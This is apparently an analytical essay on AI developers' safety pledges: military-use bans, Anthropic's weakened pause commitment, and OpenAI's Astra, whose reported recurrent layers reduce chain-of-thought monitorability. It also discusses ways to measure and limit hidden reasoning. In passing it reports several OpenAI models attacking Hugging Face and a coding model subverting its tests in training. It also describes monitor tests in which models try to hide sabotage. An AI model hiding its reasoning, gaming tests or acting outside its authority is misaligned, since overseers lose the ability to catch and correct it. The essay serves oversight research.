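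OpenAI may have broken its old policy before changing it. Army Technology reports that a spokesperson said the company was "already working with DARPA," the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was "not clear" whether the old policy would have allowed this. OpenAI said this within days of the change, so the work had probably begun under the old policy. If "military and warfare" was a blanket ban, working with DARPA broke it. But OpenAI had listed the phrase as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, so the ban can fairly be read as not covering work to secure software. On that reading, OpenAI didn't need to delete the phrase to work with DARPA on these tools.

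The usage policies were also rules for customers, so at most OpenAI had promised to enforce them. If it didn't, a ban could fail without any change to its wording. In 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the military ban. By January 2024, US military personnel appeared to be using the technology to speed up paperwork, judging by some of the custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform.

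The narrower rule allowed military analysts to use ChatGPT to interpret data or write code, and Palazzolo expected it to open a lucrative market. The critics' objections did not deter OpenAI, and by 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted it among the companies actively seeking defence partnerships, along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute says all four had previously banned military applications. That fairly describes OpenAI's old policy but overstates Google's, because Google said from the start that it would keep working with the military.

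A company can keep a narrower pledge even when doing so loses it business. The Future of Life Institute also recounts that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. When journalists later pressed Dario Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. But he also said he didn't know how the military had used the system, so although Anthropic may well have kept its promise, his assurance doesn't establish that it did.

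### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge was far more detailed. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing dangerous capabilities with the precautions they required. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay new models or both "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level.

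Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model every three months, and also each time its effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if the test proved overcautious and Anthropic had written better ones. Otherwise, it first had to define the next safety level and put in place the measures for containing a model at that level. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and executives would decide whether to delete them.

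Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency," for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's proposals, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect."

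Anthropic loosened the policy several times before it dropped the pledge. In October 2024 it replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates and extended the testing interval from three months to six. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, that the same revision widened the emergency exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level before developing models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that ASL-3 security need not stop theft by sophisticated insiders. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that month, Anthropic still described the policy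 as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and has no general pledge to pause. Anthropic commits to delays in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, that term means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

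- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

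If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

| Situation when Anthropic's safeguards fall short | 2023 | October 2024 to February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Pause, unless interim measures are enough | Delay while the lead lasts |
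| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause, unless interim measures are enough | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| The model is dangerous but not "highly capable" | Pause | Pause, unless interim measures are enough | Maintain ASL-3 protections, with no stated commitment to delay |

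The third situation is the one that a race is most likely to produce.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement the same day. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved much harder than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had done less than it had hoped, and the higher safety levels might require protections that no company could provide alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider. Williams and Freund report a further argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold,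 since doing so could trigger a pause.

Many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to think that openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping one Anthropic wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the exception had always made the pledge conditional.

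This last point is true of the 2024 text but much less true of the 2023 original. A rogue state on the verge of causing a global catastrophe is very different from a competitor with weaker safeguards. People who relied on the original had good reason to think the pledge was firm, and Williams and Freund themselves say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

There is no clear evidence that Anthropic broke the pledge before dropping it. The company says it met the ASL-3 standard and took precautions when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. If so, the pledge never required it to pause. But Anthropic ran the tests and judged the ambiguous results itself. The March 2025 change is harder to assess, because a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards in May could well have been in training before Anthropic dropped the rule about defining the next level's tests. Anthropic dates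 its policy versions, but developers rarely publish the dates of their training runs.

### Does it help to hold back alone?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that catastrophic risk depends on all developers. It said that if one paused while others kept developing AI with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen." Its argument implies that pausing alone could make the world less safe, which is a stronger claim than the familiar one that restraint is pointless if rivals continue.

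Whether that is true depends partly on the type of risk. Someone who wants to misuse AI needs only one sufficiently capable model and will choose the one with the weakest safeguards, so a single developer's pause may achieve little. But if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model, each developer adds to the risk. Suppose four developers each independently have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If one stops and nothing else changes, this falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%, so the pause removes most of the risk that developer was adding.

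The pause backfires only if it raises the risk from the other developers enough to outweigh the risk it removes. In this example, the risk from each of the remaining three would have to rise by about a third, from 5% to more than 6.6%. This could happen if the careful developer's research or example was keeping its rivals safer. The percentages are invented, but Anthropic would need to establish that a pause would make its rivals this much more dangerous relative to the risk removed, and its policy doesn't estimate this effect.

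Anthropic's account suggests that acting first can influence rivals. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. It also says it implemented the ASL-3 safeguards alone at reasonable cost. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such frameworks, and say the frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. They also think a pause would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to address the collective problem.

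However, a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by pausing, so rivals that copied the framework might not have copied a pause. In 2022, Anthropic held back the first Claude, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off a race anyway, which also supports Anthropic's argument. This evidence justifies attaching some conditions to the pledge, but it is much weaker support for dropping any commitment to delay whenever a close rival has weak safeguards.

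The argument applies differently to weapons. An army that one company turns away can often find another supplier, and according to the Future of Life Institute, xAI is committed to deploying its systems for military use "without ideological constraints." Google allowed for this in its 2018 principles by promising to consider, among other factors, whether a technology was unique or generally available. But people who refuse to build weapons may not want to take part in killing, in which case a competitor's willingness to do the work gives them no reason to change their minds.

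### The July 2026 finding

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Seven outside experts had graded nine companies on mostly public evidence gathered up to 3 June.

The finding rests on a separate change at each company. Anthropic replaced its unilateral pledge with one that depends on competitors. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, and the update "leaves room for adjustments" to its requirements depending on what competitors do. Google DeepMind in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework. A reviewer also judged that Meta had backslid on pausing, though this charge is the least specific of the four.

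Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pledges, which readers can check by comparing the companies' documents. Anthropic's documents support the finding, but the institute is too harsh when it describes the new policy as mere "consideration" of a pause, because Anthropic still commits to delays in two situations.

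One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Williams and Freund had warned in the spring that other companies might use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But conditions based on rivals' behaviour predated 2026, as Anthropic's own policy had contained one since October 2024. Anthropic also kept its C+ and first place in the index despite the retreat.

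### What publication did and did not secure

Because these pledges were public, anyone can check what each company promised and when it changed the text. Readers can confirm that OpenAI once banned "military and warfare" uses without relying on one investor's memory. Anthropic lists dated versions of its policy, most with the changes marked, so readers can trace the gradual loosening that preceded version 3.0.

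But someone has to check published pledges for changes. Nobody would have learned of the deletion from OpenAI's changelog entry, and The Intercept's reporting did far more to publicize it.

Each company also remained free to change its pledge after publishing it. Google said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. Anthropic's policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, but gave no one outside the company a say. In 2023 Anthropic promised to publish any change before implementing it. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it may publish a change on the day the change takes effect, as it did with version 3.0. It issued three more versions over the next three months.

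A longer notice period would have made the pause pledge more useful to others. Anthropic could have promised, for example, that any weakening of the policy would not take effect until six months after it was announced. Employees, rivals and governments would then have had time to respond while the old pledge was still in force. The delay would probably have caused Anthropic little difficulty in February 2026, because the company said the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

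## OpenAI's Astra and the expectation that AI reasons in readable text

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published their pledges on weapons and pauses, so critics could quote them. Many AI safety researchers also expect developers to keep their models reasoning in readable text, but it is much harder to find who promised this, or in what words. When OpenAI appeared to depart from this expectation in September 2026, a former employee said the company seemed to be violating a red line. The closest thing to a written version of that red line is a 2025 position paper.

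### What the 2025 paper asked of developers

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the text a model writes while reasoning gives developers a rare chance to catch bad intentions, but one they could easily lose. The 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the British AI Security Institute and several independent research groups. One was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The authors noted that the views were their own and not necessarily those of their institutions.

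The authors expected the text to be revealing partly because models need it for long reasoning. Almost all frontier models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Within a single pass, information only moves up the stack. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back in, so any long enough chain of dependent steps must go through the text. Models may also write down reasoning they could do without writing, but the authors trusted this tendency less because later training could remove it.

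They named four developments that could make the text less useful. Developers might scale up reinforcement learning until the text drifts away from ordinary language, grade the reasoning directly, put indirect pressure on it by grading the answers that follow, or adopt architectures that let a model reason at length in its internal numbers. One example they cited of such an architecture was a 2025 research model with recurrent depth, the technique that OpenAI later reportedly used in Astra.

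The authors asked frontier developers to do three things:

- develop evaluations that show when a chain of thought is monitorable enough;
- publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards (the reports that developers issue with new models) once credible evaluations exist;
- weigh monitorability alongside other safety evidence when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

None of these excludes an architecture. If a new design lacks a monitorable chain of thought, developers "might consider whether to proceed," and should record the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. Korbak and colleagues described a case in which a developer could justify a small loss of monitorability because the training method that caused it had made the model much better aligned. They also warned that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form "may trade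 off against more effective safety interventions." A developer that measured its model's monitorability, published a bad result and released the model anyway could say that it had done most of what they asked.

### The Information's report and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its next model, Astra, with recurrent depth. Its source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development," according to Hashim. The technique passes data through some of a model's layers several times before the model writes anything. This gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model, but also lets the model do more of its thinking without writing it down.

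Several of Pachocki's co-authors on the 2025 paper were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now "massively increase the recurrence," as Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes him. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several other experts told Fortune that rivals would probably copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July in which several OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.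 Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened.

Pachocki replied on X that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and had worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. He wrote that the depth of computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4," a model from 2023. He also expected monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes," and promised more details about Astra's architecture later.

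He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He and several colleagues said, by Kahn's account, that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning readable, which comes close to confirming that it used some. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI directed him back to Pachocki's post. On 9 September, after the release, Raschka (2026) still treated the architecture as rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

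OpenAI did publish results on monitorability, and they showed a decline. According to The Stack, Astra often produced shorter chains of thought that "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs," and more often left them empty or nearly empty. OpenAI said it was confident that changes in architecture had not caused the decline, which it linked to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without first putting them into words.

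That explanation doesn't rule out recurrence as a deeper cause. Extra steps between words are one possible source of this ability, and if they produced it here, the architecture reduced monitorability indirectly. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, and says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing Astra with an otherwise similar model trained without loops. It may have done so on a small scale, but outsiders can't run the comparison.

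### Did the companies ever agree?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the strongest claim that OpenAI broke a shared rule. He wrote, before Pachocki replied, that if The Information was right, the company appeared to have crossed "one of the few redlines" in the industry. He did not say who had set the redline, when, or whether any company had accepted it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI safety, called the rule a "taboo" that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to establish, and described it as working hard to keep chains of thought faithful and monitorable "for as long as we can."

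The difference between the two descriptions matters for judging Astra because any recurrence crosses a red line, but a company can use some recurrence and still be working hard to preserve monitorability. Pachocki said more or less that OpenAI was doing the latter.

Neither man claimed that companies had made a private agreement. No company has published an agreement either, and the 2025 paper did not commit its authors' employers to anything. Apart from the paper, there are only companies' statements about their own practice, such as Pachocki's remark that strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring is "a core goal of our current research program." Some evidence also suggests that other companies did not regard the technique as off limits. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays, at third hand, The Information's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed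 it too. This is weak evidence, because a company may discuss a technique in order to decide against it.

An undisclosed agreement can't be ruled out, but the record supports only a norm that many researchers shared and some companies endorsed in general terms. People could still reasonably object when OpenAI seemed to weaken it. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that the people arguing in September had written the warning together. They agreed that readable reasoning was worth preserving but had never settled which acts would fail to preserve it.

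### How recurrent depth works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the data pass through all the layers once, from bottom to top. A frontier model probably has around 100 layers, but the blog Astral Codex Ten uses a much smaller example.

Take a model with four layers. Normally the data go through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then the model writes a token, so it takes four steps. Now suppose layers 2 and 3 form a loop that runs three times. The data take the path

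1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4,

which is eight steps before the model writes anything. In general, if a layers run once and b layers run k times, there are a + kb steps. Here that is 2 + 3 × 2 = 8.

The looped model needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary eight-layer model, but it stores only four layers of weights. It is less capable than a model with eight different layers because the second and third rounds apply the same knowledge again. Astral Codex Ten compares looping to giving a mathematician more time, and adding real layers to hiring a better mathematician.

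Looping has practical limits, at least for now. Each extra round uses computation that could have gone into writing more tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to balance the quality of each token against the number of tokens. Models also learn to reason partly from text in which people reason, and nobody has a comparable supply of examples of unwritten thinking. These limits make it less likely that a developer will loop a model a million times. However, they depend on training methods, and Greenblatt's main fear is that developers will gradually scale up hidden reasoning until almost none of the model's reasoning appears as text.

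In recurrent depth, the loop ends when the model writes its next token. Other designs let the hidden computation continue from one token to the next, either by carrying an internal state along the text or by feeding the model's final internal state back in place of a written token. These designs allow far longer chains of hidden computation.

### Counting the unreadable steps

Counting layers works for a toy model but is less exact for real ones, because developers disagree about what a layer is and some layers do more computation than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines a more exact measure called opaque serial depth. It breaks a model's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers and marks the points a person can read, such as the tokens in the prompt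 and the chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path from one readable point to the next.

Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Multiplying a thousand pairs of numbers adds 1 to the depth, because none of the multiplications depends on another's result. Summing four numbers adds 2, because the model can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Summing 1,024 numbers adds 10, the base-2 logarithm of 1,024. In one worked example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9.

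The same function can be computed in many ways, so the definition uses the shallowest. It also limits the size of the computation, because otherwise a huge table of ready-made answers could replace any amount of reasoning.

For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a later paper from Redwood Research, use a variant of this measure that comes out at roughly

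depth = layers × (4 log₂ w + log₂ n + 17),

where w is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it), n is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. Suppose the four-layer model has a width of 1,024 and reads 4,096 tokens. Each layer then contributes 4 × 10 + 12 + 17 = 69.

- The plain model has a depth of 4 × 69 = 276.
- The looped model has a depth of 8 × 69 = 552.

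If the plain model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its depth is still 276, because the count restarts at each readable token. If it instead passed its internal state forward 1,000 times without writing, the depth would be 276,000. Doubling the depth with a loop is a small change by comparison.

For a large model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the same formula gives a plausible depth of 9,000, or 90 per layer. If the middle 50 layers run three times, the data go through 200 layers and the depth is 18,000. That is slightly more than the depth of the deepest open model that reasons in text, which Redwood puts at no more than 17,000. Making the text eight times as long would add only 3 per layer.

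### A comparison with an unpublished figure

OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 has. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Pachocki's argument with made-up figures of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. A model within a factor of two of GPT-4 could have up to 240 layers if GPT-4 has 120, but only 160 if it has 80. Outsiders also don't know whether Pachocki was counting layers or elementary operations, or whether his figure covers the largest number of loops Astra can run or only the number it normally runs.

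Nobody outside OpenAI could check his comparison, because both of its terms were secret. His critics couldn't establish that Astra was dangerously deep, either. Most of them said their claims held only if The Information's report was correct, and the report's single anonymous source apparently didn't say how many loops there were. *What is neuralese?*, a critical essay published the day after the report, concedes that OpenAI's argument about depth is plausible but objects that outsiders have no direct evidence for it.

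If Pachocki was right about the factor of two, Astra probably doesn't reason mostly in secret. GPT-4 could do little in a single pass, and a model twice as deep would still have to write down most of a long argument. But depth has grown so slowly among open models that Redwood equates a doubling with years of ordinary scaling. Some of that growth may already have happened at OpenAI between 2023 and 2026, with or without looping. The comparison, if it can be trusted, makes the most alarming readings of the report unlikely, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI has gained from looping or how far it intends to go.

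OpenAI could easily have made half of the comparison checkable by publishing the older model's depth. By 2026 that model was three years old, so its depth can't have been much of a trade secret. OpenAI could also have compared Astra with an open model such as Google's Gemma 3 27B, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 11,662 by hand.

### What counts as neuralese

Both sides also argued about whether Astra uses neuralese, but they meant different things by the word. *Reflections on Neuralese* starts from the idea of moving chain-of-thought reasoning out of words and into the numbers a model uses within a single pass. *What is neuralese?* uses the word for the looping step, which connects one pass to the next. Today's models make that connection with text, and a model uses neuralese if it does so with a stream of numbers instead. The essay calls Astra a hybrid because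 it reportedly loops some internal layers but still needs a written chain of thought to reason well. Hashim's broader description covers any reasoning that models do "in their heads," in a form humans can't reliably read.

Every transformer passes unreadable numbers from layer to layer, so the broadest definition of "neuralese" would cover all of them to some extent. People who use the word as an accusation must therefore mean either a particular kind of loop or too much hidden reasoning. OpenAI denied that Astra is a neuralese model. The denial is correct if such a model must do long hidden reasoning, but debatable if one internal loop is enough.

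A promise to avoid neuralese would have the same problem, so a developer making one would have to choose a more exact rule. There are three main candidates.

### A ban on recurrence outside text

A categorical rule would forbid any loop that doesn't pass through readable text. *What is neuralese?* comes closest to advocating such a rule, since it describes partial recurrence as an obvious step towards full neuralese and says regulation or employees should prevent the shift. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote more tentatively that "we may want to avoid recurrent architectures" to keep models' reasoning readable, but they did not announce a policy for Google DeepMind.

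The line appeals to supporters because everyone can see where it is. They compare it to the taboo on nuclear weapons, which covers even the smallest nuclear bomb although some conventional bombs are more powerful. Once countries argue about which nuclear weapons are small enough to use, there is no obvious place to stop. Similarly, a company that accepts two loops will struggle to explain why three are unacceptable.

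But a developer could comply and still build a model that does a lot of hidden reasoning. It could stack 1,000 separate layers without a loop. It could also store three copies of layers 2 and 3 and run them one after another. This model would perform the same eight steps as the looped one, but its diagram would contain no loop. To cover this case, the rule would have to count layers with identical weights as a loop, but the developer could then make the copies slightly different.

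The rule also needs to define text, because a model could otherwise satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose by writing words that serve only as a code for its internal numbers. Under Redwood's definition, the most careful so far, text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material that humans understand, if it contains only tokens that had a meaning in that training, and if the developer has not changed the model to use the tokens as some other kind of data. Redwood deliberately allows ordinary training even if it makes the text illegible in practice, so a model that had drifted into private jargon would still comply.

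One fact about a model's design is enough to prove a breach of a rule against any looping. An inspector with access to the code could find a loop without running the model, and an employee could reveal it in a sentence, as The Information's source may have done. If the report was accurate, OpenAI would have broken such a rule, however few times Astra loops.

The best objection is that a model can break the rule without being much more dangerous than one that follows it. A 60-layer section that runs twice gives a model roughly as many hidden steps as 120 ordinary layers, and nobody complained when developers added layers. The rule might also come too late, because Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights are public, already contains layers that carry an internal state along the text. Redwood finds the resulting depth somewhat concerning. A strict ban would cover this model as well as Astra,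 so developers would have to decide whether to exempt existing designs before they could agree on a ban.

### A limit on unreadable steps

A threshold rule would allow a model to take at most X steps between readable outputs, whether or not it loops. Pachocki assumes this view in his reply, and *What is neuralese?* reports that others at OpenAI have argued the same way. Sheffield and colleagues provide a measure that suits such a rule, though they only ask developers to track and report it.

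The rule applies equally to a looped model and an ordinary model of the same depth, which removes the main objection to a ban. It also applies before training begins, when the plan is still easy to change, because a developer can calculate the depth from the architecture, training method and settings it intends to use.

Its most obvious weakness is that nobody has set X, so in September neither OpenAI nor its critics could show whether the company had stayed below the limit. Redwood's figures show no open model that reasons in text above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A limit of 34,000 would therefore probably allow all existing models and exclude a large model that passes its internal state forward even a handful of times. It would also leave plenty of room for loops, since in the example above a developer could run all 100 layers three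 times and reach only 27,000.

If X is a multiple of an earlier model's depth, the choice of that model matters more than the size of the multiple. Pachocki compared Astra with one fixed model. If each new model could instead have twice the depth of the one before, depth could increase 32-fold in five generations without any developer breaking the limit.

A developer may also be able to change the number of loops after an inspection, a possibility that *What is neuralese?* raises about Astra. Some research models vary the number from one token to the next. If the number can be changed, a developer could easily evade a limit that covered only the normal setting. Redwood thinks the most important figure is the greatest depth that a developer uses in practice, but that the greatest depth at which the model would still perform well could also be informative.

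A breach would also be hard to prove mathematically. Depth is defined by the shallowest way of computing what the model computes, which is generally intractable to find. In practice, people calculate the depth of one version of the computation, which gives an upper bound. A bound below X proves that the developer complied, but a bound above X doesn't prove a breach, because a shallower version might still exist and the developer could go on claiming that it does. The remedy is to apply the limit to the calculated bound and name the procedure for calculating it. Google DeepMind has published a program that calculates such bounds automatically, which could serve as a starting point.

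Some results will still look wrong. For example, Redwood's measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open model, a high depth because of long chains of very small calculations, and Redwood considers this a flaw in the measure.

The most serious objection is that depth shows how much a model could think without writing, but gives little evidence of whether the writing is honest. The measure leaves out most of the effects of later training, so a shallow model that has learned to write misleading reasoning would pass. It also counts a looped step the same as a step through a new layer, though the looped step may add much less. Astral Codex Ten asked Fable, an Anthropic model, to estimate both effects. Fable estimated that doubling the layers with loops would be worth 0.03 of a model generation, and doubling the real layers about 0.25. This is only an AI model's guess, but if it is even roughly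 right, a limit on depth would be much too strict on loops or much too lenient on layers.

### A test of whether the monitor still works

An outcome-based rule depends on whether a monitor can still catch the model misbehaving, regardless of the model's design. In the version some safety researchers favour, a developer would give its model a hard sabotage task, try seriously to get the model to complete it unnoticed, and have another AI system of similar ability watch for it. The developer would use the model, even internally, only if the monitor caught the sabotage. The third request in the 2025 paper is similar but weaker, because under it developers would consider monitorability in such decisions without having to meet a pass mark.

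This rule directly addresses what people care about. A developer could use recurrence if it also found a way to read the model's internal numbers, but it would have to stop using a model whose text had become useless for other reasons. Neither of the other rules would require that.

The test can give a misleadingly good result if the developer makes only a half-hearted attempt to get the model to hide its sabotage, or if it trains the model until its reasoning looks acceptable to the monitor. The second risk is why developers have separately promised not to show graders the reasoning. Simpler tests have similar gaps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning that leads to the answer). Text can score well on both in ordinary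 tasks and still leave out a plan to do harm.

The number of trials matters too, because a small sample can miss rare failures, as it could have with OpenAI's misconfigured grader. A developer would need roughly 300 trials without a miss to be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of sabotage attempts. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of sabotage tested. People who read chains of thought often notice problems that nobody thought to test for.

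To prove a breach, an outsider would need the test results and evidence that the developer used the model despite them. If the model passed but the monitor missed real misbehaviour, that would suggest the test was too easy, but the developer would still have kept its promise. In Astra's case, OpenAI's own results showed that monitoring had become less effective, but this was not a breach because no one had set a pass mark.

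The best argument against relying on this rule alone is that the developer runs the test after it has spent a great deal of money on training, when hundreds of employees want to release the model. Whether the test was hard enough is a matter of judgment, and everyone at the company has a reason to judge it generously. If the model fails, the proper fix may be to retrain it with a different design, but a developer would be far more likely to patch it and repeat the test. Supporters reply that it is easier to stop a model with evidence that it is hard to monitor than with a theoretical argument against its architecture. They may be right about a model that fails badly, but if models became harder to monitor gradually over several generations, no single result would be clear enough to stop a release.

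The next table applies the three rules to five designs, using figures from the 100-layer example above and the illustrative threshold of 34,000.

| Design | Depth | Ban on recurrence | Limit of 34,000 | Monitor test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary layers, clear text | 9,000 | Allows | Allows | Probably allows |
| The same, but training has made the text illegible | 9,000 | Allows | Allows | Probably forbids |
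| 100 layers, with the middle 50 run three times | 18,000 | Forbids | Allows | Depends on the result |
| 1,000 ordinary layers | 90,000 | Allows | Forbids | Depends on the result |
| 1,000 hidden thoughts in a row, each a full pass | 9 million | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, unless somebody can read the hidden thoughts |

A developer could commit both to a limit on depth before training and to a monitor test before using the model. The limit would rule out the designs most likely to fail the test, so the developer would less often have to decide whether to give up a finished model. Redwood describes depth as a complement to direct tests of monitorability for much the same reason.

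All three rules require someone outside the company to see the design or the results. Redwood Research has separately proposed that developers report regularly, with external verification, how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning or hidden communication between copies of a model. The proposal sets no limit, so a developer could accept it without giving up any technique. If OpenAI had reported this way since GPT-4, Pachocki could have given two verified figures in September, and his critics could have argued about whether the increase was too large.

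## The promise not to train on a model's written reasoning

Even without changing a model's architecture, a developer can make its written reasoning misleading, because training can teach the model to omit thoughts that lower its score. Some developers say they try to avoid this by hiding the reasoning from the grader during reinforcement learning, so that the grader scores only the model's actions and answer.

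A model's written reasoning is useful for catching cheating. In one experiment, OpenAI had a monitor read a coding model's chain of thought along with its actions and outputs. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests that the model's code had to pass. During training, the model found two such tricks that affected nearly all of its tasks.

Developers who make this promise commit only to not scoring the reasoning itself. People often call this "not training on the chain of thought", which is imprecise because RL reinforces everything the model wrote in a high-scoring attempt, including its reasoning.

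### What the developers have said

In May 2026, OpenAI said that it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL. Under its broader September guidelines, automated graders should not see the reasoning at all. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, lists the September item as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought," which would rule out much more if read literally.

The guidelines also make the rule part of OpenAI's decisions about training runs. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the documentation, and each should be able to veto the run. If OpenAI carries this out, someone with the power to stop a run will have to consider whether graders can see the reasoning. This adds a check that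 the May sentence did not require, but the people with the veto all work for OpenAI.

It is easier to infer Anthropic's rule than to find a statement of it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes the exposure of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to unclear priorities about whether to avoid it at all. It describes later exposures as technical errors, which implies that by then Anthropic meant to keep the reasoning away from graders. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published an equally explicit rule, so outsiders have no promise to hold them to, though these companies may follow the practice anyway.

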